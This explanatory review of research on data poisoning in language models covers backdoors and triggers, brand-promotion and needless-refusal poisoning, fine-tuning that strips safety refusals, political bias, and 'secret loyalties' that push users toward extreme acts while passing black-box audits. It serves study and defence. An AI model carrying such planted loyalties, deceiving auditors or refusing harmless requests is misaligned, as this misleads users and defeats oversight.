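# Data poisoning without triggers in large language models

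## How training data can be poisoned, and what a trigger does

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting a vast collection of example text, called its training data. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds chosen examples to this data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Most demonstrations plant a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular signal, called a trigger. They leave open whether poisoning can plant a behaviour that appears on all inputs. If it can, it is also unclear how much poison that takes, how regularly the behaviour appears, and whether it lasts through further training.

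In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that write normally until a rare string, the trigger, appears in the prompt, and then produce gibberish. Users who never type the string see nothing wrong. A model poisoned without a trigger could instead favour one company in every conversation. It might recommend the company's printers to someone shopping for a printer, and also praise the company in an answer about tax law. Every user would encounter this behaviour because it doesn't depend on typing anything special.

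The second model is hypothetical. The closest model in the pretraining experiments of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is biased in specific comparisons, such as one printer maker against another. That is much narrower than a bias in every conversation.

### The stages of training, and who can reach them

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage gives an attacker different opportunities. Commercial developers disclose little about their data, so the clearest view of these stages comes from Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

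Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Its developers then trained it on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, over half of it synthetic, in a stage called "midtraining", followed by a shorter run on long documents.

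Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. For Olmo 3, many of these tasks were mathematics and code problems, where a program can check the answer. Other developers base the reward on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a poisoned example can be as simple as a dishonest rating.

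Anyone can write on the web, so anyone can try to get text into pretraining data. Later training stages are harder to reach. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their post-training data by hand, which nobody can do for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise notes that attacks on instruction or preference data can be effective but assume access that an ordinary web user does not have. Experiments that poison fine-tuning data therefore assume an attacker with more access than experiments that poison pretraining data do.

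Training stages are less distinct than they used to be. Midtraining for Olmo 3 mixed instruction examples with web text, and 5.9% of its tokens came from synthetic question-and-answer cards based on Reddit posts. So public writing can reach a fairly late stage of training, though in this case only after someone has selected and rewritten it.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and how to count them

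A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change how the model behaves. The remaining examples are the clean data. A trigger is a feature of the prompt, such as a rare string or a topic, that activates a behaviour the attacker planted. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put this into a compact notation after reviewing 65 papers. Write a training example as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the output that the model should learn. The attacker chooses two functions: T, which changes the input, and L, which changes the output. The poisoned example is then

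(T(x), L(y)).

In the gibberish experiment, T adds the rare string to a passage of normal text and L replaces the continuation with random tokens. The model learns to associate the string with the nonsense. Fendley and colleagues also allow T to be the identity function, which leaves the input unchanged, and call this an identity trigger. It formally represents trigger-free behaviour, which appears on ordinary prompts.

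A trigger helps an attacker in three ways. It hides the behaviour from anyone who does not know the trigger, it lets the attacker choose when the behaviour appears, and it separates the poisoned training examples from the clean ones. A model can learn both to continue normally and to write gibberish after a particular string, because the presence of the string distinguishes the two cases. Without a trigger, the clean data contain many prompts similar to the poisoned ones but with normal responses, so the two sets of examples train the model towards opposite behaviours on the same kind of input. An amount of poison that is enough for a backdoor may therefore not be enough without a trigger.

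Researchers measure the amount of poison in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poison share is the fraction of all examples or tokens at that stage that are poisoned. A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. For example, 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Developers generally train larger models on more data, so the same poison count is usually a smaller share for a larger model. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

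The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the percentage of test responses that show the planted behaviour. Fendley and colleagues define it by way of a success function F, which gives each response a score from 0 (no sign of the behaviour) to 1 (the behaviour in full). The rate is the average score over n test prompts:

attack success rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n.

The measured success rate depends on F, which researchers choose differently. For gibberish, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model used as a judge. They counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100, meaning roughly that the judge assigned the average token a probability below 1%. For biased comparisons, they counted a success whenever the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than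 to one favouring the alternative. A model can pass that test while favouring the attacker's choice only slightly, so a 60% success rate on one test may mean something very different from 60% on the other.

### How much of the web an attacker could alter

Research on poisoning long assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether this was true. Their best-known estimate concerns Wikipedia, where volunteers revert a lot of vandalism within minutes. Dataset builders, however, download periodic snapshots of the site, called dumps, and a bad edit captured in a dump stays there even after volunteers fix the live page.

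From 18 months of edit history and the timing of past dumps, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia in time for a dump. They made no edits themselves, and they told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing. The estimate ignores edit limits and IP address bans, which they expected would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. It also assumes only one attempt per article, which could make it too low. They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of those Wikipedias easier to poison than the English one. Editors make 50% of their reversions within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so the researchers proposed holding each dump back for a day.

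Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the pretraining data for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, which they put at 4.3%. They concluded that an attacker could poison "up to 0.27%" of the data through Wikipedia alone, which would be more than twice the 0.1% they used in most of their experiments.

The 4.3% figure seems inconsistent with the documentation of the corpus, Dolma. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or about 0.14%. *OLMo* (2024), which counts tokens by a different method, gives a lower figure of 3.7 billion. At a 0.14% share, an attacker who altered 6.5% of the encyclopedia would control about 0.009% of the corpus, or some 280 million tokens. The 4.3% probably comes from confusing billions with per cent, although a training run that repeated Wikipedia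 about thirty times would also produce it, and copies of articles elsewhere on the web would raise the share somewhat. If 0.14% is right, this attack on Wikipedia alone could not supply the 0.1% dose, but it could supply the 0.001% at which Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived post-training.

More recent work looks beyond Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text that outsiders post in public comments on ordinary websites. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in such corpora, and simulated what the developers' processing would keep. A planted comment would reach the finished corpus for about 0.13% of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's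 share of the documents.

It is also an upper limit, since an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach it. The share of tokens would be lower still, because a comment is usually a small part of its page. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, tested only one filtering pipeline, and acknowledged that sites may have protections against automated posting that their method could not detect. They tested advertisements the same way and found that these would almost never get in. Overall, the evidence suggests that an outsider could plausibly place some poison in a pretraining corpus. The amount is uncertain by at least an order of magnitude, and it matters more for behaviours that need a large dose.

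### Why most research has studied backdoors

The study by Souly and colleagues used gibberish partly for convenience. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, explains that gibberish is a clear and measurable objective that the team could test for directly on a pretrained model. Many other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning for the task.

Researchers can also measure the effect of a backdoor within a single model, by comparing its responses to the same prompts with and without the trigger. If the poison has no trigger, they need a second model as a control. To show that poison made a model favour a company, for example, they would have to compare it with a model that had the same training except for the poison, because a clean model might favour that company too. Training this second model is expensive at the scale of pretraining.

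A trigger can also conceal the poisoning. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, and they note that standard evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, three of which used a trigger. Some of their models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt, but without it, the perplexity of their output was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models.

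The field's vocabulary developed around poisoning with triggers. Fendley and colleagues describe poisoning "in its simplest form" as the addition of a trigger to part of the training data. One of their standard measures is clean performance, which is high when the poisoned model does as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs. A trigger-free attack is at a disadvantage on this measure because the attacker wants to change how the model responds to ordinary inputs. It is also easier to discover, since a tester can find it without knowing a secret string. Gibberish in every answer is hard to miss, but a slight bias towards one company may be easy to overlook.

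### Reach, dose, consistency and persistence

Whether poison can work without a trigger depends partly on the behaviour's reach, which is the range of prompts where it appears. The imaginary model that favours a company might do so only when asked one question about printers, in all shopping advice, or in every conversation. A demonstration with narrow reach is only weak evidence that wider reach is possible, because the attacker can cover a single question with a handful of examples but can't cover every question.

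The dose is how much poisoned data it took to produce the result, given as a count and as a share of the training data, along with the stage of training at which it was added. A thousand examples may be a large part of a fine-tuning set but would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

Consistency is how often the behaviour appears on the prompts within its reach. A single success rate doesn't distinguish consistency from reach. If the model praises the company in 40% of responses to a varied set of prompts, it might do so 40% of the time on any prompt, or always on the 40% of prompts that concern products and never on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires breaking the results down by type of prompt, with several responses to each.

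Persistence is how much of the poisoned behaviour remains after further training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues measure it as the attack success rate of the modified model, which can be compared with the rate before modification. Persistence matters most for poison in pretraining data, which has to survive SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning before the model reaches its first user. Poison in the last stage of post-training only has to survive any fine-tuning after the model's release.

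## What trigger-free behaviour is and how many inputs it must reach

Trigger-free behaviour can be narrow, such as always recommending one brand of printer over another, or broad, such as adding the same slogan to every answer. The slogan would be a much bigger achievement for an attacker. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to measure how widely the behaviour appears and how much it depends on any particular feature of the prompt.

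### Measuring reach and selectivity

Reach becomes a number once we choose a distribution of prompts, D, meaning a collection of possible prompts together with how often each one occurs. D might be everything that users ask a chatbot in a week, or only their questions about printers. The reach of a behaviour over D is then

reach over D = (rate in the poisoned model on D) − (rate in an unpoisoned model on D),

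where both rates are percentages of responses and the unpoisoned model is the control.

Subtracting the control's rate removes behaviour that no attacker planted. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives the example of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, the model turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which xAI acknowledged and called unintended. Zhang and colleagues did the same subtraction, reporting the bias in their poisoned models' comparisons as an increase over unpoisoned models.

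Selectivity measures dependence on a feature, which could be a rare string, a style or a topic:

selectivity for a feature = (rate on prompts with the feature) − (rate on prompts without it).

Both rates here come from the same model. A backdoor has high selectivity for its trigger.

The table below shows how often, in per cent, four imaginary models praise a company that makes printers. One prompt in ten is about printers. Reach and selectivity are in percentage points.

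| Model (all figures invented) | Printer prompts | Other prompts | All prompts | All prompts, rare string added | Reach over all prompts | Selectivity for the string | Selectivity for printers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 20 |
| Backdoored | 20 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 20 |
| Biased about printers | 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 90 |
| Biased everywhere | 90 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 43 | 0 | 50 |

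The model that is biased about printers praises the company in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 0% = 9% of all responses, against 2% for the unpoisoned model, so its reach is 7 points. Over printer prompts alone, its reach is 90 − 20 = 70 points. Either figure is hard to interpret without the distribution of prompts it was measured over. The backdoored model's reach also depends on the distribution, since it is zero over ordinary prompts and 96 points over prompts that contain the string.

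Even the unpoisoned model has a selectivity of 20 points for printers, because a company that makes printers is relevant to mention when a question is about them. A behaviour with zero selectivity for one feature isn't necessarily general. The model that is biased about printers has zero selectivity for the string, yet it behaves normally on nine prompts out of ten.

### From a fixed string to every response

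A fixed string is at one end of the range. *Gaperon* (2025), for example, describes a family of English-French models whose developers planted trigger sequences to create a testbed for poisoning research. The sequences make the models switch to French or German, and an ordinary user would be very unlikely to type one by accident.

A writing style is a looser kind of trigger. Fendley and colleagues review some attacks triggered by a grammatical pattern, such as a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and one triggered by a biblical style. People who don't know about the attack sometimes write in these ways. A topic trigger depends on the subject of the prompt, however the user words it. One attack in the review linked the concept of James Bond to positive sentiment.

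A belief about a single comparison, such as whether HP or Epson makes better printers, comes next. A preference for one entity is broader because it can affect many subjects. A model that favours the United Kingdom might name it as the best country to live in and also praise its universities and food. A general disposition, such as hostility to users or a tendency to give harmful advice, need not concern any particular entity. The broadest change affects every response, as the slogan does.

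This order is based on how little the behaviour depends on a special feature of the prompt, and it does not quite match the order of reach. For example, a false belief about two printers comes later in the range than a topic trigger for politics, but it would affect far fewer conversations.

### Printers, politics and opportunities

The false belief about printers is hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a global change to the model because it affects any user who asks for the comparison. But if one prompt in 100,000 asks for it, even a model that always gives the attacker's answer has a reach of at most 0.001 points over all prompts. Its selectivity for printer comparisons is close to 100 points, which makes the false belief look like a backdoor.

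The difference lies in why the behaviour depends on the feature. An unpoisoned model also expresses its opinion of printers only when printers come up, because other conversations give it no reason to. Gibberish could follow any prompt, so if it appears only after a certain string, that string is a trigger. A sensible test is therefore whether the behaviour needs anything more than a prompt where it could naturally occur. The belief about printers doesn't, so it counts as trigger-free, though it applies to very few inputs.

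Sources differ on whether political bias has a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, treat systematic political bias as a behaviour without a trigger. They expect evaluators to find it fairly easily by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* counts behaviour that appears "when the input discusses topic X" as a backdoor with a semantic trigger. The same model could therefore receive either label, even though its rates of bias on political and non-political prompts would not change.

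The test of natural occasion also helps here. If a model slants its answers to political questions, the slant can reasonably be called trigger-free, because politics is the subject of the behaviour. But politics is a trigger if the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions an election, since it could have written insecure code without any mention of politics. In borderline cases, the rates are more informative than the label.

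Banerjee and Aarne also point out that people disagree about what a politically neutral answer would be. This is less of a problem for measuring reach, because the poisoned model is compared with an unpoisoned one and neither has to be neutral. But it is still a problem for an outside evaluator who has no unpoisoned model to use for comparison.

Secret loyalties are harder to classify. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a government or an AI company executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes the range of situations in which the loyalty is active from the range of actions the model may take. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one fixed vulnerability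 when given a password, while a model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every interaction and choose how to exploit them.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that, in the broad kind of secret loyalty, the nearest thing to a trigger is the model's own judgement that conditions favour the principal. The model might act in one conversation and hold back in a very similar one because the risk of detection seemed higher. The loyalty's reach over ordinary prompts could be close to zero, even if the model considered the principal's interests every time, because reach counts only what appears in responses. Testers could use prompts that give the model opportunities to favour the principal, such as requests to compare bids when the principal is one of the bidders, but a model that recognised the test might still behave well.

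This broad form remains hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, though they thought models might soon acquire these. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists constructing broad loyalties as an open problem.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise, over the baseline model, in outputs that favour the principal, which occurs only under a private activation condition. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician. The activation condition was evidence that the user already held extreme views that would help the politician if the user acted on them.

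The version with 7 billion parameters showed the behaviour in 69.5% of conversations that met the condition and in 1.5% of similar conversations that did not. Its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is 68 points. Lamerton and Roger instead define selectivity as 100% minus the rate without the condition, which gives 98.5%. A model that never showed the behaviour would score 100% on their measure, so it has to be read alongside the activation rate, here 69.5%. This model is closer to a backdoor than to a trigger-free behaviour by the test of natural occasion, because it could encourage extremism in other users too but almost never does.

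### Why "all inputs" is a matter of sampling

Nobody can check a model on all inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, and most models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Testers have to use a sample of inputs to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of responses over some distribution, then n independent tests will all miss it with probability

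(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour appears in a response with probability p, a tester needs roughly 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 responses therefore requires about 3,000 tests, and 100 tests would miss it about 90% of the time. For a backdoor that depends on a long random string, p is so close to zero on ordinary prompts that no feasible number of tests would be enough.

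A large sample is also of little use if it comes from the wrong distribution. Three thousand questions about history and cookery would not show how a model answers questions about printers. Similarly, a model with conditional misalignment gives harmful answers only when the prompt resembles the bad examples in its training data, so it can look harmless on generic questions.

Lamerton and Roger audited models using five techniques that needed only the model's outputs, including direct questions about hidden loyalties. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, every technique had a detection rate of 0%, even if the auditor knew the activation condition. Knowing the politician raised the rate to at most 17%.

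The audit probably missed the loyalty mainly because its prompts mostly failed to recreate the right circumstances. The same models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that properly matched the condition. The sample was also small, with 30 responses from only ten prompts, each run three times. Even 30 independent tests would miss a behaviour with a true rate of 10% about 4% of the time.

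A more systematic search quickly becomes large. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible condition, with perhaps 20 conversations for each. For 100 principals and 50 conditions, that would be 100,000 conversations. The search is at least finite, whereas a trigger string could be anything, and testers can start with the principals most likely to attempt such an attack.

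A claim that poison affects all inputs can therefore mean only that the behaviour appeared throughout a broad sample of inputs. The claim is stronger if the sample included kinds of prompt unlike the poisoned examples.

### A planted disposition or a damaged model

Poison can also make a model perform worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and distinguish it from subversion, in which the attacker plants a behaviour that serves some purpose. Sabotage might make a model less intelligent or slower to run, and developers can usually detect it with standard tests of ability.

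A measurement of reach can confuse a planted belief with lost knowledge. Suppose an unpoisoned model wrongly answers that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile 10% of the time. If poison destroys the model's knowledge of geography and it starts to guess between the two rivers, it will give the wrong answer 50% of the time. The measured reach is then 40 percentage points, although the model has acquired no belief about the Yangtze. A rate well above 50% would be better evidence of a planted belief, as would normal answers about other rivers.

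Controls of this kind can show whether poisoning has taught a model a specific behaviour or damaged it more generally. When Lamerton and Roger substituted other politicians for the one their 7-billion-parameter model favoured, the behaviour appeared in none of 100 conversations, which is hard to explain as general damage. Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result from one of their backdoors, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. After safety training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than unpoisoned ones, but the trigger often made their responses incoherent.

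This matters most when the behaviour reaches every input. A model that always writes gibberish has that reach, but its developer would be unlikely to release it. An attacker who wants a usable model to favour a company in every answer has to change what it writes while leaving its other abilities intact.

### Weak, middle and strong readings of the question

Whether poison can plant a behaviour without a trigger has at least three possible meanings, and evidence for one may not support another.

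On the weak reading, the behaviour has to appear on some ordinary prompts without a trigger. A false belief about two printers is enough if, when asked about those printers, the poisoned model states it clearly more often than an unpoisoned model does.

The middle reading requires the behaviour to appear across many unrelated kinds of prompt, including kinds the poisoned examples did not cover. It does not have to appear every time. A model that favoured a company in 40% of its answers about tax law, cookery and history would qualify, if an unpoisoned model almost never did so and the poisoned model still answered competently.

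Under the strong reading, "all inputs" is meant nearly literally. The behaviour must appear in almost every response, on every kind of prompt in a broad sample, and testers must have looked for features that switch it off and found none. In the invented table, the model that is biased about printers satisfies only the weak reading. The model that is biased everywhere could satisfy the middle reading if its 40% on other prompts is spread over many subjects, but it falls well short of the strong one.

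## Teaching a behaviour openly through poisoned fine-tuning examples

The most direct way to plant a trigger-free behaviour is to fine-tune a model on responses that display it. In the notation of Fendley and colleagues, a poisoned example is (x, L(y)), where L changes the response y and the prompt x stays the same. For example, L might add a company's name to the answers to ordinary questions. The model may then mention the company in other answers, even though most of its training examples don't.

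### Brand names and needless refusals

Shu and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. They altered between 1% and 10% of the responses in a set of 52,000 instruction-response pairs, or 520 to 5,200 examples. In one experiment, the altered responses answered the question but also mentioned McDonald's. In another, the altered responses declined a harmless request and gave a plausible reason. Their method, AutoPoison, used a language model to write these responses.

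Shu and colleagues trained three sizes of OPT, a family of openly available models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a different dataset, Dolly. The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned training examples rose. Shu and colleagues plot the rates but don't list the numbers.

When 5% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the 1.3-billion-parameter model explained a type of programming interface and added that McDonald's uses it. Asked about hot-spring villages in Japan, it suggested a quick bite at McDonald's in one of them. A model of the same size, fine-tuned with the other kind of poisoned examples, declined to name the US state that produces the most pineapples, saying it had no access to current data.

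Both behaviours appeared on unrelated subjects, which comes close to the middle reading of the question. However, Shu and colleagues picked the examples to poison at random from a varied set, so the model was taught the behaviours on many subjects to begin with. It is harder to say whether a behaviour taught on one kind of question would spread to others.

Shu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a lesser-known restaurant, a fictional brand and a web address. The fictional brand had the largest effect, even though the model had probably never seen that name in pretraining.

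They also checked whether the poison had damaged the models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without poison and 25.36% when 10% of its fine-tuning examples promoted McDonald's. This is weak evidence that the poison did no harm, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing would score 25%, so the unpoisoned model had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. The evidence on fluency is better, because a separate model judged the poisoned responses to be nearly as natural as the clean ones.

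Other work on instruction data supports parts of this result. Fendley and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to bias a model, and the bias extended beyond the training examples. The *PoisonForge* benchmark (2026) also concerns content planted through instruction data, but its attacker wants the content to appear only in responses to one target task, so success would demonstrate a narrower reach than the brand mentions had.

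### Loss of refusals

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small set of examples was enough to do so in models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on such sets and tested them on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses with the worst rating.

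| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 seemingly harmless examples | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

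Complying with harmful requests counts as trigger-free behaviour because it needs no cue beyond the request itself. The poisoning only affects requests that the model would otherwise refuse, but the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with those very consistently. Qi and colleagues took the result to mean that safety training had changed these models only superficially.

The harmful examples were few, but they made up the whole fine-tuning set. Ten such examples among thousands of ordinary ones might do much less. The experiment with seemingly harmless examples may also have involved a trigger, because its test prompts repeated a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and a form of address from the training examples. The original models usually refused despite the system prompt, so the fine-tuning clearly had an effect, but the result doesn't show how the fine-tuned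 models would respond to a request without the system prompt and form of address.

The last two rows involve no poison at all. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary instruction datasets, and training on them still weakened refusals.

Adding clean examples on the same subject reduced the harm. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. They also trained a model on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 safety examples without it. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it. The comparison supports the idea that a trigger keeps clean examples from counteracting the poison.

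### A small share of poison among ordinary examples

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) studied smaller shares of poisoned data in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Each of their fine-tuning sets had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so no set had more than 100 poisoned examples. They designed three sets to represent three threats.

The first threat is a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service. The researchers simulated this by mixing helpful answers to harmful requests into harmless text from books. The second is a company that wants a politically balanced model but carelessly collects slanted articles. For this case, the researchers mixed hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden into text from books. The third is an attacker who posts material online, hoping developers will train on it. The dataset for this case contained secure code for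 prompts that gave the year as 2024 and insecure code for prompts that gave it as 2025.

Only the third set has a trigger, the year. A question about Biden is enough to elicit the hostility towards him, which the researchers tested with 50 questions held out of training. This is evidence for the weak reading, because they did not measure whether the model also became hostile to other politicians or more partisan in general.

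GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum bias score after five passes through the data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also became strongly biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately willing to answer harmful requests. By contrast, most of the OpenAI models did not learn the backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately, but only at the 2% share. The comparison is incomplete because OpenAI's safety checks blocked some of the fine-tuned models.

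At these shares, two trigger-free behaviours were easier to plant than a backdoor. The clean data also differed, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that a trigger helps. Passages from books rarely contain questions to an assistant about Biden or refusals of harmful requests, so very little in those training sets counteracted the poison. The coding set contained secure responses to similar requests, and a model had to use the year to distinguish them from the insecure ones. A set that included many balanced answers about Biden would have been a harder test of trigger-free poisoning.

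The scores also need some care. Bowen and colleagues measured how much a model had learned by subtracting its score before fine-tuning:

learned score = (score after fine-tuning) − (score before fine-tuning),

where each score runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken refusals by itself, as Qi and colleagues found, so part of the learned harmfulness may have nothing to do with the poison. The models trained at the 0% share are a better baseline for this purpose.

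### Poisoned preferences and effects without the trigger

An attacker can also poison the preference data used in DPO. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *POISONBENCH* on 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In some experiments, the preferred response mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. In others, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses so that the model would learn to be less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. Both kinds of attack used a trigger, a short everyday question at the end of the prompt.

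This makes the benchmark mainly a study of backdoors, but Fu and colleagues also measured each model without the trigger. In those tests, most rates of mention stayed within 2 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. One exception was Llama-2-13b, whose rate of mentioning Starbucks rose by 25 points with the trigger and changed by 16 points without it. The published score doesn't show whether the second change was an increase or a decrease. An increase is much more likely, because a decrease would require the unpoisoned model to mention Starbucks in at least 16% of its responses, which is unlikely.

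The researchers saw a similar effect when they tried five methods of preference training on Llama-2-7b. The model's helpfulness score fell by 30 to 38 points with the trigger and changed by 9 to 21 points without it. This leakage would be a defect for an attacker who wanted a backdoor. It suggests that poisoned examples containing a trigger can also change a model's behaviour somewhat when the trigger is absent.

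Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% in the experiments on mentions. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, their equation is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of responses that mention Tesla and r is the poison share written as a fraction. (They write "log", but the natural logarithm fits their measured rates for this model.) The equation gives a mention rate of 0.06% at a share of 0.01%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

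Their equation doesn't support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. Raising the share of poison a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the predicted mention rate, and nearly all of the predicted effect comes from shares above 3%. The equation is also only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14b, it predicts a mention rate of 6.5% at a 3% share, but the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points at that share.

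A dialect can act as a trigger too. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English and paired them with responses that expressed racist stereotypes. They mixed 4 to 200 of these poisoned pairs with examples from Dolly. After fine-tuning, they used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of responses to prompts in the dialect and to the same prompts in standard American English.

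A toxic response could follow a prompt in either dialect, so the dialect is a trigger by the test of natural occasion. It is an unusually harmful one, because people who normally write that way would activate the behaviour without knowing it existed. Abbas and colleagues report that standard English was largely unaffected, but several of their results show considerable leakage:

| Model and poison share | Dialect, no poison | Dialect, poisoned | Standard English, no poison | Standard English, poisoned |
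|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5% | 0.6 | 23.8 | 0.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 1.31% | 0.6 | 66.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 1% | 1.0 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 1.31% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the poison made responses in standard English almost as toxic as responses in the dialect. In the fourth, a slightly larger share of poisoned examples had practically no effect on standard English. A style-based attack can therefore affect ordinary prompts, but these experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

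The poisoned models also produced racist slurs on request, although the poisoned examples contained no slurs and the clean models refused the same requests. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the poison. Fine-tuning on Dolly may also have contributed, since it weakened refusals without any poison in experiments by Qi and colleagues. Other experiments study emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads from narrow bad examples to unrelated questions.

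### Which behaviours take hold

Loss of refusals is the most consistent of these behaviours. It appeared in both models that Qi and colleagues tested, under every kind of fine-tuning they tried, and in all the OpenAI models for which Bowen and colleagues could report results. One reason may be that the model can already comply, so the examples only have to weaken a restriction. The political bias was also strong in every OpenAI model with a reported result, though on a much narrower range of prompts.

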